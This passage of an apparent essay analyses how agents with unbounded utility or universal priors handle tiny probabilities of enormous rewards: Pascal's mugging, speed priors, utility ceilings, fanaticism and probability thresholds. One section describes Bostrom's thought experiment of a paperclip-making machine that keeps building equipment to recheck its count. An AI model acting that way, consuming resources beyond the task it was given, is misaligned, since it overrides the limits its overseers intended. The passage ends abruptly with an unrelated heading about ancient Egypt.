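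Karnofsky's adjustment therefore works for Pascal's mugging if the prior already has suitable tails and the agent knows how unreliable the claims are, but it doesn't show how to obtain such a prior. An agent with a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function has tails far heavier than a Cauchy distribution's, and applying Bayes' rule to the mugger's claim won't make them thinner.

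### Penalising long computations

Schmidhuber (2002) pointed out in *The Speed Prior* that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a prior that favours data a computer can produce quickly. This kind of prior might also lower the probability of extravagant promises, since simulating 3↑↑↑3 lives takes a very long time even if the program is short.

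Suppose the prior divides each program's probability by the number of steps it runs. If a life takes at least one step to simulate, a program of L bits that simulates N lives has a probability of at most 1/2^L × 1/N. This is the combined penalty again, but the prior doesn't refer to people or to what the agent values.

Penalizing long computations works only if large rewards take long computations to produce. Suppose the agent values the number shown on a screen and can read up-arrow notation. A program can print two 3s with k arrows between them in roughly k steps, and needs only about log₂ k bits to specify k. The program's probability falls roughly like 1/k², while the number it prints grows faster than any tower of exponents, so the expected utility diverges.

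The penalty also distorts ordinary beliefs. One program might simulate every distant galaxy in full, while another simulates only the light reaching Earth, and both predict the same observations. If the second runs 10^20 times faster, it is more probable than the first unless its code is at least 66 bits longer. An agent with this prior may come to believe that most of the universe doesn't exist. If it values life in those galaxies, it will then neglect that life without any evidence that the galaxies aren't there.

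### Assuming that opposite promises cancel

A simpler proposal is to pair every promise with an equal and opposite one, so that the chance of saving N people cancels the chance of killing them. An agent could have a prior that gives both outcomes in each pair exactly the same probability.

Even slight evidence will upset the balance. Suppose saving and killing a googol people each start with a probability of 1 in 10^30, and the mugger's saying "save" makes saving more likely than killing by one part in a trillion. The probabilities then differ by 1 in 10^42, and multiplying that by a googol still gives an expected 10^58 lives. Yudkowsky argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that even if the priors matched to the necessary decimal place, the mugger's words wouldn't be exactly as likely under both hypotheses.

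With infinitely many hypotheses, the total can also depend on which gains are paired with which losses. This can happen when the gains and losses each have infinite sums, as it did for the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. Cancellation is safe when something guarantees it, as when a hypothesis gives the same reward whatever the agent does, but uncertainty about whether an effect will raise or lower the reward doesn't guarantee it.

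### Giving infinite rewards zero probability

An agent can avoid Pascal's wager by giving zero probability to every hypothesis that promises an infinite reward. But conditionalization only scales probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero, and the agent could never change its mind, even if it found itself in heaven. If the agent adds up its utility over time without discounting, it would also have to rule out quite ordinary hypotheses, such as that it will enjoy one unit of utility a day forever.

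The exclusion also doesn't help with finite rewards, and it can make matters worse. In the earlier example where R(n) = 3^n but hypothesis 5 promised an infinite reward, the agent settled on hypothesis 5, which had a probability of 1 in 32. Excluding that hypothesis raises the other probabilities by about 3 percent and leaves only finite rewards, so the agent again prefers each later hypothesis to the one before.

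A more drastic version gives zero probability to all but finitely many hypotheses. Expected reward is then finite as long as each hypothesis's reward is finite, but with R(n) = 3^n the agent has the same fixation as when it counts only the first N hypotheses. If the agent later thinks of a new hypothesis, conditionalization cannot raise that hypothesis's probability above zero. This repair changes the agent's beliefs, unlike a rule that ignores small probabilities only when the agent makes a choice.

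### Whether beliefs should depend on wants

One objection to penalties tied to reward is that they're wishful thinking in reverse. The size of the universe doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about the people in it. Yet under the range penalty, an agent that cares about everyone would think a large universe much less likely than an agent that cares only about its own comfort would, even if both had seen the same evidence.

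The leverage penalty has a better answer, because it counts the people affected, not utility. If few people can hold great power over others, anyone should doubt that they are one of them, whatever they value. Yudkowsky asked what reality would have to be like for the combined complexity and leverage penalty to be correct. His tentative answer is a multiverse containing every computable universe, each with an amount of "magical-reality-fluid" that halves with every extra bit of its program. Each universe divides its fluid among everything in it, so each element of a universe with N elements gets 1/N of that universe's share. He chose the silly name to signal his confusion about the idea. Still, it shows that the two penalties are compatible, and it bases them on where observers are instead of on what they value.

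No such picture supports the range penalty, but an agent can make the same choices without the strange beliefs. Suppose a small universe and a large one start out equally likely, with ranges of 10 and a million units. Dividing each probability by its range makes the small universe 100,000 times as likely as the large one. A second agent could keep even odds and instead divide its utilities by 10 in the small universe and by a million in the large one. Its products of probability and utility match the first agent's, apart from a common factor, and new evidence changes both agents' products in the same proportions, so they always choose the same action. The second agent has ordinary beliefs about the size of the universe, but its utility is no longer unbounded, because the best and worst policies differ by exactly one unit in either universe.

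## Put a ceiling on utility

Dividing utilities by the size of the stakes limits how much any outcome can matter to an agent without changing its prior. A ceiling also leaves the prior alone, but sets the limit directly by letting no outcome count for more than some number C.

If utility has a ceiling of C, no action can have an expected utility above C, whatever the prior, because expected utility is an average of possible utilities. The agent also needs a floor, because unlimited threats can do as much damage as unlimited promises. Utility has no natural unit, so a ceiling is meaningful only relative to ordinary gains. Here, a ceiling of 1,000 means that nothing is worth more to the agent than 1,000 times a sure reward of 1.

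### How high the ceiling is

Suppose that R(n) = 3^n in the running example and the agent must back a single hypothesis. With a ceiling of 1,000, the first six rewards are 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and 729, and every later one counts as 1,000. Backing hypothesis 6 is worth 729/64, or about 11.4. Backing hypothesis 7 is worth 1,000/128, or about 7.8, and the value halves at each step after that, so the agent backs hypothesis 6.

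| Ceiling | Hypothesis the agent backs | Its probability | Value of backing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 11.4 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 130 |
| 10^12 | 25 | 1 in 34 million | 25,251 |
| 10^100 | 209 | 1 in 8 × 10^62 | 6 × 10^36 |

Raising the ceiling tenfold moves the agent about two places down the list and divides the probability of the hypothesis it chases by a little more than four. Rewards above the ceiling all count the same, so among hypotheses that promise such rewards, the agent prefers the most likely one, as under Schlesinger's rule for infinite rewards.

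Any ceiling eventually stops the agent from moving to ever less likely hypotheses, but a high one may stop it too late to help. With a ceiling of 3↑↑↑3, the agent would back a hypothesis whose number is a tower of threes only one three shorter than the ceiling. The agent may also stay fixated on a single unlikely hypothesis. In the earlier example where every reward was 1 except R(40) = 10^15, a ceiling of 10^12 reduces the value of backing hypothesis 40 from 909 to 0.91, which is still more than the 0.5 the agent gets from hypothesis 1. The agent switches to hypothesis 1 only if the ceiling is below about 550 billion.

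It's easy to check whether a ceiling is low enough. If the ceiling is C, hypotheses with a combined probability of p can add at most p × C to an action's expected utility. With a ceiling of a million, hypotheses with a combined probability below 1 in a million can't outweigh a sure gain of 1.

An agent can have a ceiling on its utility and still prefer larger rewards. If a reward of x has a utility of Cx/(x + C), utility always rises with the reward but never reaches C. With C = 1,000, the agent still backs hypothesis 6, and with C = 10^12 it still backs hypothesis 25.

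### A lottery that beats itself

Convergent sums are convenient, but there is also an argument that preferences without a ceiling are inconsistent. It uses three conditions. Antisymmetry means that the agent never prefers both A to B and B to A, so it never prefers anything to itself. Unbounded utilities means that there is an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. In terms of choices, the agent would give up any prize on the list for a fifty-fifty chance of the next prize or nothing, and it prefers a fifty-fifty chance of the first prize to nothing. Dominance means that if we replace every possible result of a lottery with something the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new lottery.

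Now consider a lottery that gives nothing with probability 1/2, prize 1 with probability 1/4, prize 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Replace each result with a coin toss that the agent prefers:

| Result | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Coin toss for prize 1 |
| Prize 1 | 1/4 | Coin toss for prize 2 |
| Prize 2 | 1/8 | Coin toss for prize 3 |
| Prize 3 | 1/16 | Coin toss for prize 4 |

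By dominance, the agent prefers the new lottery to the original. But the new lottery gives prize 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, prize 2 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, and it gives nothing with probability 1/2 because half of all the tosses fail. These are the same probabilities as in the original lottery, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

Hyperreal or surreal utilities don't avoid the contradiction, because the proof doesn't use expected utility or assign a number to any prize. It doesn't even assume that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries.

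The prizes don't have to double in value either. Suppose an agent would accept every one of the devil's trades from earlier, each of which multiplies lifespan by ten and the chance of survival by 0.999. Suppose it also holds a lottery with a 0.001 chance of immediate death, a 0.001 × 0.999 chance of one year, a 0.001 × 0.999^2 chance of ten years, and so on. Replacing each lifespan with the devil's next offer, and death with a 0.999 chance of one year, again produces the same lottery.

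An agent could avoid this by treating all infinitely good gambles as equal, since it would then reject dominance. A second proof uses a weaker version of dominance, which requires only that replacing each result of a lottery with one at least as good makes a lottery at least as good as the original. But it also assumes transitivity and that a chance of a good thing is worse than having it for certain.

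This proof starts with a lottery that gives nothing with probability 1/3, prize 1 with probability 2/9, and each later prize with two thirds of the probability of the one before. It first replaces prize 1 with nothing, then pairs each remaining prize with an equal probability of getting nothing. Each pair is a coin toss for a prize, and the agent prefers that coin toss to the previous prize, so the proof replaces the pair with the previous prize. None of these changes can improve the lottery. Yet every prize is now a third more likely than at the start, with prize 1, for example, rising from 2/9 to 8/27. The original lottery is equivalent to a 3/4 chance of the final one, so it should be worse, but the steps imply that it is at least as good.

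An agent that treats all infinitely good gambles as equal can also avoid this proof's conclusion, but it must then value a one-in-a-million chance of such a gamble as highly as the gamble itself.

That escape also fails if losses are unlimited. Suppose a lottery pays 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. We can group the payoffs in pairs, starting with the first and second. On its own, the first pair is a gamble with a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of −3, so it is worth −1/3. Every later pair is worse, so the lottery should be no better than nothing. But we can also leave the first payoff by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. The first payoff is then worth 1, the first pair is also worth 1 (2/3 × −3 + 1/3 × 9 = 1), and every later pair is worth more, so the lottery should be at least as good as a sure gain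 of 1.

All these proofs need a lottery with infinitely many possible results, so one reply is to exclude some infinite lotteries. *Utility need not be bounded* offers axioms for rational choice that allow unbounded utility, in response to the argument that utility must be bounded because the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms imply it. The new system treats the St Petersburg game as a "second-class citizen" and excludes a version with alternating gains and losses.

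So an agent can consistently have unbounded utility if its beliefs never include the troublesome lotteries. This doesn't help an agent with a universal prior and an unbounded computable utility function, because that prior always gives the St Petersburg game some probability.

### A ticket with no fair price

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how such preferences cause trouble in practice. Its character Lin values every dollar equally. She maximises expected value when a gamble has finitely many possible outcomes, and she prefers any option that is sure to do at least as well as another and might do better.

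Lin wants to bid for a ticket to the St Petersburg game. If the game paid nothing after the first n tosses, the ticket would be worth n dollars to her. The full game is better than the shortened game for every n, so the ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so anything worth more than every finite sum is also worth more than the ticket. So no sure thing is worth exactly as much as the ticket. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no system of utilities can describe Lin's preferences, including the surreal utilities that Chen and Rubio propose.

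Lin gets a ticket anyway. Someone in Long Beach then offers her 100 dollars to swap it for another St Petersburg ticket, played with a different coin. The trip costs only 50 dollars, so Lin goes. On the doorstep, she learns that the other ticket has paid only 16 dollars. Her own ticket is worth more to her than 116 dollars, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have kept it whatever the other ticket had paid, so she could have known before she left that she would refuse the swap and lose the 50 dollars.

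Lin can lose money even if she foresees the offer. In another version, the other ticket's owner will visit Lin, tell her what her own ticket has paid, and then offer to swap tickets if she adds 100 dollars. Lin knows that she would accept whatever the result, and she dislikes that prospect now. So she pays 50 dollars to avoid the visit, although she could have heard the result and kept her ticket for free.

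Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose exactly one event on a finite or infinite list will happen, and each has a positive probability. Under the principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each event, it is at least as good overall. Lin prefers the other ticket given any result for her own, and she prefers her own given any result for the other. She would even give up any known prize for a one-in-a-million chance of a new ticket, so under the principle she should prefer that chance to her current ticket even before she learns what the ticket pays.

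A defender of unbounded utility could say that the principle works for finite lists but shouldn't apply to gambles that are better than all their possible results. Russell and Isaacs reply that the usual reasons for accepting the principle don't depend on the length of the list. People who violate it pay to avoid information and reject advice from better-informed friends who share their goals. Both seem as irrational when a question has infinitely many possible answers as when it has ten. To exploit Lin's preferences in practice, someone would have to offer her a gamble with unlimited prizes, which no real casino can pay. But an agent with similar preferences can also lose because of its own beliefs, if it seriously considers worlds with unlimited rewards.

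Russell and Isaacs require only Limitedness, which rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. They don't conclude that every utility must be a finite number below some ceiling. For example, someone may value a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park, and so compare options by the chance of the aquarium, using the chance of the park only to break ties. That person's utilities are pairs of bounded numbers in which the first number always takes priority.

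Limitedness rules out a sequence in which each hypothesis promises a reward infinitely better than the last, such as one where hypothesis n promises ω^n. But Limitedness can hold if the rewards have a highest order, and the agent may still fixate on the most important kind of reward, however small its probability.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give the main argument against a ceiling in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They use the devil's trades to show that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive.

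A theory is timid if, in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff more than makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. More precisely, however strictly we define "slightly lower", there are a finite payoff x, a positive probability p and a slightly lower positive probability q such that, for every finite payoff y, getting x with probability p is no worse than getting y with probability q.

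A theory is reckless if, for every finite payoff x and every positive probability p, there is some finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure. This is almost the same as fanaticism, the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the prize is large enough.

A theory is non-transitive if it ranks some A above B and B above C, but doesn't rank A above C.

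A theory must be timid, reckless or not transitive. If it isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in probability. An agent that starts with a sure payoff can therefore keep trading for larger, slightly less likely payoffs until the probability is as low as you like. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

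A ceiling on utility makes an agent that maximises expected utility timid. Suppose it values a life of T years at T/(T + 1,000), which never reaches 1. It accepts the devil's first six offers and then has a 99.4 percent chance of living a million years, a lifespan with a utility of about 0.999001. The seventh offer multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999, and even the longest possible life has a utility below 1, so no lifespan can make up for the loss. The agent refuses ten million years and would also refuse 10^50,000 years. Without a ceiling, for any payoff x and any probability p, however small, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so the agent is reckless.

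The agent's seventh decision may seem reasonable, since a million years is a lot to risk. So Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which the possible loss is tiny. A raffle has a 10 percent chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine usually saves 10,000 lives, but 1 percent of the time it fails and saves only 999. The next version usually saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each later version usually saves ten times as many lives as the one before, but one fewer if it fails.

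Each machine seems much better than the last. After 1,000 improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that ranks this no higher than a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 must reject at least one of the improvements. For example, an agent that values saving L lives at L/(L + 1,000) accepts six improvements and rejects the seventh. It turns down a 9.9 percent chance of saving ten billion lives instead of one billion because it would also have a 0.1 percent chance of saving 993 instead of 994.

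An agent near its ceiling also becomes extremely cautious in ordinary gambles. Suppose ten billion years of happy life brings an agent very close to its ceiling, and it can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives it ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives it 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the agent may choose the first, because the extra second of misery matters more to it than the extra years. A ceiling can also make the value of an action depend on events that the agent can't affect. That objection belongs with the alternatives to expected utility.

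Recklessness has drawbacks too. For any reckless theory, we can choose x₁ so that a 1/2 chance of it is better than a sure x₀, then x₂ so that a 1/4 chance of it is better than a sure x₁, and so on. A gamble that gives xₙ with probability 1/2^n for every n is then better than each of its possible results. Anyone who accepts transitivity and recklessness must therefore reject one of two principles. The first is that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The second is that a prospect is better than a gamble if it is better than every one of the gamble's possible results. This argument doesn't rely on expected utility theory.

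Recklessness also makes it hard for an agent to give up on infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite rewards are impossible. They can build a finite utopia or spend their resources looking for an infinite reward. If they prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite one, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure will make them more certain that they're wasting their time, but they'll continue unless they become completely certain.

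Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and recklessness unattractive, and say this makes it reasonable to take non-transitivity more seriously. Someone who wants to limit an agent's pursuit of unlikely hypotheses has more reason to prefer timidity. A timid agent refuses some gains that seem obviously worth having, but a reckless one can keep giving up ordinary goods for ever less likely rewards. This preference doesn't settle how high the ceiling should be. Raising it makes the agent refuse fewer good trades but also lets it pursue less likely hypotheses.

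### Is utility ours to choose?

Yudkowsky answered McGee's argument for bounded utility by saying that we shouldn't change our utility function to avoid a paradox about infinite bets. In his view, the paradox gives someone who loves life without limit no reason to love it less.

Part of this reply confuses always preferring a longer life with having no ceiling on utility. An agent that values T years at T/(T + 1,000) prefers a longer life to a shorter one at every length, but its utility never reaches 1. In decision theory, a utility function describes how an agent chooses between gambles, so it doesn't have to be proportional to how good the outcomes are. An agent could believe that a life twice as long is always twice as good, but be so averse to risk that its utility function has a ceiling.

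The reply is harder to answer when it concerns choices between gambles. Russell and Isaacs quote an example from Arntzenius and colleagues in which Methuselah says he would give up a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of living longer, provided it offered enough extra years. This preference seems coherent, but it means his utility has no ceiling, unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar.

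McGee's 1999 paper, which argues for bounded utility, raises a similar worry. A ceiling implies that a person should be willing to give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today, if those years are far enough in the future. Suppose someone values T happy years at T/(T + 1,000) and a Snickers bar at a billionth, and expects to be happy until the thousand years begin. They should make the trade if those years start more than about 32 million years from now. Russell and Isaacs, who quote McGee's objection, point out that it assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever the person's future holds, but they still find the preference strange. They call Methuselah's preferences fine and say they aren't sure what to think.

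A ceiling on utility may require a person to give up preferences that seem reasonable. Someone designing an agent, by contrast, chooses its utility function and can decide which gains it should refuse. An observer predicting an existing agent's behaviour can't choose the function, and has to infer whether it has a ceiling from the gambles the agent accepts.

Even a designer who is almost sure that utility should have a ceiling can lose the ceiling's protection. Suppose an agent is unsure which utility function is correct, maximises expected utility, and prefers option A to option B whenever every function it takes seriously ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks A higher. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that the agent's own utility must then be a weighted sum of those functions, with a positive weight for each, so it has no ceiling if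 any one of them has none.

If the agent in the running example gives a weight of 0.999 to the utility function with a ceiling of 1,000 and 0.001 to one with no ceiling, hypothesis 6 is still worth about 11.4 and beats every other hypothesis up to number 23. But hypothesis 24 is worth 16.8, and each later one is worth more than the one before, so the agent still chases ever less likely hypotheses. Beckstead and Thomas note that an agent could avoid this by acting only on the theory it thinks most likely, but then it would ignore the other theories even when its options were equally good according to that one. A designer can also put a ceiling on the combined function.

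### Doubts near the ceiling

An agent whose utility has a ceiling may get close to it and still use a lot of resources to get closer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are real. Further checks make success slightly more likely, so the machine may keep building equipment to check again.

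Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the machine thinks there is a 1 in a million chance it has miscounted. Each recount finds half of any remaining errors, which the machine can then correct. The first recount is worth half of a millionth, the next a quarter of a millionth, and so on. All future recounts together are worth no more than a millionth, but if they use up nothing the machine values, it never has a reason to stop. If each recount lowers utility by a billionth, the machine stops after nine.

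The promised reward doesn't grow here, so this differs from the pursuit of ever larger rewards that a ceiling prevents. The machine keeps investigating ever smaller doubts because it has no other use for its resources. Other goals would give it a reason to stop, since counting would use up resources it needs for them. A deadline would too, because a machine that has to make its paperclips today gains nothing by checking them tomorrow. Asking for the paperclips as soon as possible wouldn't stop it, because it could deliver them quickly and then keep checking for ever. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, raises the question of whether there are better ways to specify limited goals, so that a request for ten paperclips doesn't lead a machine to use up the universe for a slightly better chance of success.

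The same thing can happen to an agent that cares about a whole society. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that life was also very good in the past, though there is a small chance that a conspiracy has hidden past horrors. The agent can give a modest benefit to everyone alive, which works only if the histories are true, or to a few people, which works only if they are false. If the histories are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds, say, a millionth to utility. If they are false, the world is far below the ceiling and helping a few people might add 0.02. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a conspiracy, helping the few has an expected value of two millionths, about twice that of helping everyone. The agent therefore helps the few, acting on an unlikely hypothesis because it leaves more room for improvement.

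A ceiling doesn't fix a dogmatic prior either, since the rewards of Leike and Hutter's agent are already between 0 and 1. Making every reward a thousand times smaller wouldn't change any of its choices.

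## Change the decision rule or accept its verdict

An agent can also keep its prior and its unbounded utility function but combine them differently. It might ignore very small probabilities, or reject an option only when another is better by a standard that almost everyone accepts. It could instead keep maximising expected utility and accept the results. On a permissive view, reasonable agents can differ in how they treat small chances of very large rewards.

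### Ignoring small probabilities

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities goes back at least to a letter that Nicolas Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton revived it in 2014 and 2019, respectively.

Suppose the agent in the running example ignores every probability below 1 in 10,000. It still considers hypothesis 13, at 1 in 8,192, but not hypothesis 14, at 1 in 16,384. If R(n) = 3^n, the agent backs hypothesis 13, which has an expected reward of about 195. It would make the same choice if R(n) were 10^n, because the threshold excludes less likely hypotheses however large their rewards. The agent stops moving to ever less likely hypotheses, but it may stay fixated on one just above the threshold. It could also accept about 9,200 of the devil's trades before its chance of survival fell below 1 in 10,000.

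Unlike a prior that gives unlikely hypotheses zero probability, this rule lets evidence raise their probabilities above the threshold.

Smith argues that real agents can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so rules for practical decisions must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that an agent may ignore an outcome with probability zero, so with a margin of error it may also ignore one with a probability close to zero. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) replies that the new rule would need a margin of its own. If the agent may ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000, it may also ignore those below 2 in 10,000, then 3 in 10,000, and so on up to certainty.

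Smith seems to favour a threshold that varies with the decision. Such a threshold gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. But when an option has finitely many outcomes, the threshold can lie below the probability of the least likely one. It therefore has no effect on a bet with two outcomes, and the agent in the running example would still chase ever less likely hypotheses.

Monton argues that people live only once and make too few choices for long shots to average out. Someone who took a 1 in a billion gamble every day for 80 years would have about a 0.003 percent chance of ever winning. Wilkinson grants that this matters for choices about one's own life. But he points out that the state of the world depends on countless people's choices, and some long shots will succeed if enough people take them. That reply works only if the gambles succeed or fail independently. If a million donors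 fund research that can work only if the universe has a certain structure, they will probably all fail.

### How the agent divides up the outcomes

A fixed probability threshold can give different answers depending on how finely the agent divides the possible outcomes. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, in which case the agent would lose 1,000 units, and a repair costs 1 unit. The expected loss is 10 units, so the agent should repair the dam. But if the agent distinguishes a thousand equally likely ways for the dam to fail, each has a probability of 1 in 100,000. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the agent ignores them all and doesn't repair the dam. If it also divides the dam's survival into outcomes this unlikely, it ignores every outcome.

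This is a serious problem when hypotheses are complete accounts of the world, since nearly all of them are extremely unlikely. A refined rule discards the least likely outcomes only until their combined probability reaches 1 in 10,000. The agent then discards ten of the thousand ways for the dam to fail and makes the repair. However, the agent's choice still depends on how the outcomes are described. Suppose a bet has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a jackpot and otherwise pays nothing. If "nothing" is a single outcome, the agent discards the jackpot. If the agent divides "nothing" into a million equally likely outcomes, it discards about a hundred of those instead and keeps the jackpot.

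Yoaav Isaacs and Petra Kosonen have criticised rules of this kind for conflicting with dominance, the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an option when another is sure to turn out better. Suppose a lottery has 100,000 tickets, exactly one of which will come up. For each ticket, someone offers the agent 0.001 units now in exchange for a loss of 1,000 if that ticket comes up. The agent ignores a 1 in 100,000 risk, so it accepts every offer. It gains 100 units in total and is certain to lose 1,000.

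A better version ignores the tails of each option. The agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then treats the top 0.01 percent, by probability, as no better than the outcome just below them, and the bottom 0.01 percent as no worse than the outcome just above them. If an action gives a reward of 3^n whenever hypothesis n is true, its expected reward falls from infinity to about 1,165. Dividing an outcome into equally good parts doesn't change the ranking, so the result no longer depends on how the outcomes are described. The agent can avoid the simplest conflicts with dominance by using the tails to break ties. Kosonen has shown that an agent following this rule is still vulnerable to money pumps.

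An agent that ignores the tails also still counts small differences between large probabilities. Suppose it has about an even chance of a reward of a billion, and can either add 1 unit to whatever it gets or raise its chance of the billion by 2 in a billion. The increase has an expected value of 2, so the agent gives up the sure unit for it. If 2 in a billion were its only chance of the reward, it would ignore that chance and take the sure unit. Many real choices are like the first case. A voter, for instance, slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning, which is usually already well above zero. Pietro Cibinel has argued that a rule for ignoring small probabilities can avoid fanaticism only if the agent's preferences sometimes run in a circle.

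### Rejecting only dominated options

An option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. This extends ordinary dominance by comparing only the probabilities of good and bad results, so the dominant option need not turn out better in every state of the world. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes Christian Tarsney's austere theory, in which stochastic dominance is the only rule of rational choice. The agent must reject any dominated option and may choose any other.

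On its own, this rule leaves most choices open. In the running example with R(n) = 3^n, neither backing hypothesis 1 nor backing hypothesis 2 dominates the other. Backing hypothesis 1 gives a 1/2 chance of getting at least 3 units, while backing hypothesis 2 gives only a 1/4 chance. But backing hypothesis 2 gives a 1/4 chance of getting 9 units, and backing hypothesis 1 gives no chance of that.

The rule becomes more demanding when the agent cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how much there is apart from its own choice. Call this background value B, and assume it is independent of the bets. Compare a sure gain of 1 with a probability p of gaining V. For any total u, the sure gain makes the difference when B falls short of u by no more than 1. The long shot makes the difference with probability p when B falls short by no more than V. The long shot therefore dominates if,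 for every u,

p × P(B falls short of u by at most V) ≥ P(B falls short of u by at most 1),

with a strict inequality for some u.

For example, suppose B has a Cauchy distribution with an even chance of lying within 1,000 units of its median. The sure gain gives the total a 50.032 percent chance of reaching that median. Backing hypothesis 10, which pays 59,049 with a probability of 1 in 1,024, gives it a 50.048 percent chance. The bet also gives the total a higher chance of reaching every other level, so it dominates the sure gain, even though it will almost certainly pay nothing.

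Backing hypothesis 11 gives only a 50.024 percent chance of reaching the middle value, so it doesn't dominate the sure gain. A larger reward wouldn't change this. The bet succeeds only one time in 2,048, and in half of those cases the background would have reached the middle value anyway.

So background uncertainty can make the agent prefer some long shots without forcing it to chase ever less likely ones. In the running example, backing hypothesis 6 gives the best chance of reaching the middle value, so no other bet dominates it and the agent may stop there. No bet dominates backing hypothesis 40 either, so the rule also allows the agent to back a very unlikely hypothesis, though it doesn't require descent or fixation.

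These results depend on B having heavy tails. With a normal distribution, almost all the probability below a very low level lies just below it. An extra unit then lifts the total above that level nearly as often as an extra 59,049 units would, and the sure gain of one unit is far more reliable.

Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about the value our choices don't affect is large enough to recover many expected-value judgements. We don't know, for example, how many animals have ever lived, whether their lives were good on balance, or how many other planets have life. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that long shots often dominate safe options if their probability is at least 1 in a billion, and probably even when it is much lower.

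As a rough rule, a long shot at an enormous prize dominates a sure gain if the probability of winning the prize is greater than the sure gain divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. Suppose that width is a trillion lives. A donor who could save one life for 3,500 dollars should then give the money to a project to prevent human extinction instead, if the gift has more than a 1 in a trillion chance of securing a vast future.

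Estimates of that chance fall on both sides of the threshold. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending 250 billion dollars on biosecurity could cut the risk of extinction from biotechnology by at least 1 percent of its current level. If that risk is 1 in 1,000 this century and every dollar does equal good, 3,500 dollars would reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 7 trillion, which is below the threshold. Benjamin Todd estimated, more optimistically, that 100 billion dollars could reduce the total risk by one percentage point. The same gift would then reduce it by about 1 in 3 billion, which would be enough even if survival had only a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a vast future.

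More extreme demands involve probabilities below this threshold. Anyone might be carrying an unknown germ that could wipe out humanity, and could reduce the risk by never eating in a restaurant again. If giving up restaurants is as bad as losing a hundredth of a life, dominance requires giving them up only if doing so has more than about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of preventing extinction. Below that probability, the number of future lives at stake makes no difference.

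### Accepting fanaticism

Fanaticism alone doesn't cause a descent. It implies that for any small probability, some reward is large enough to make up for it, but the agent's hypotheses may not promise such a reward. If they do, descent and fixation both remain possible, and the agent still needs a way to choose when no option is best.

Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. He gives little weight to the feeling that it is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a reason to trust our instincts less, but they aren't evidence that a 1 in 10^100 chance should ever outweigh a sure good.

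One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a series of small trades like the devil's, starting with one life saved for certain. If every trade is an improvement, the agent ends up preferring a tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives to saving one for certain. Wilkinson admits that an opponent might reject one of the trades.

Wilkinson also argues that it is inconsistent for an agent's preference to reverse when two choices differ only in scale. Suppose an agent's utility is x/(x + 1,000), where x is the number of lives saved. It prefers a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives to saving one life for certain, because the expected utilities are about 0.005 and 0.001. If both numbers of lives are multiplied by 1,000, it prefers the certain option, saving 1,000 lives, to a 1 percent chance of saving a million, because the expected utilities are now 0.5 and about 0.01.

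An agent can avoid dependence on scale by using a probability threshold instead of a ceiling, but then its preferences change abruptly at the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it prefers a 1 in 9,999 chance of a trivial reward to a 1 in 10,001 chance of any reward, however large. Wilkinson proves that an agent that rejects fanaticism must have one of these two problems if its preferences are transitive and respect stochastic dominance. Dependence on scale is easier to accept, since someone who puts a ceiling on utility has already accepted that the size of a gain affects how much risk is worth taking.

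### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

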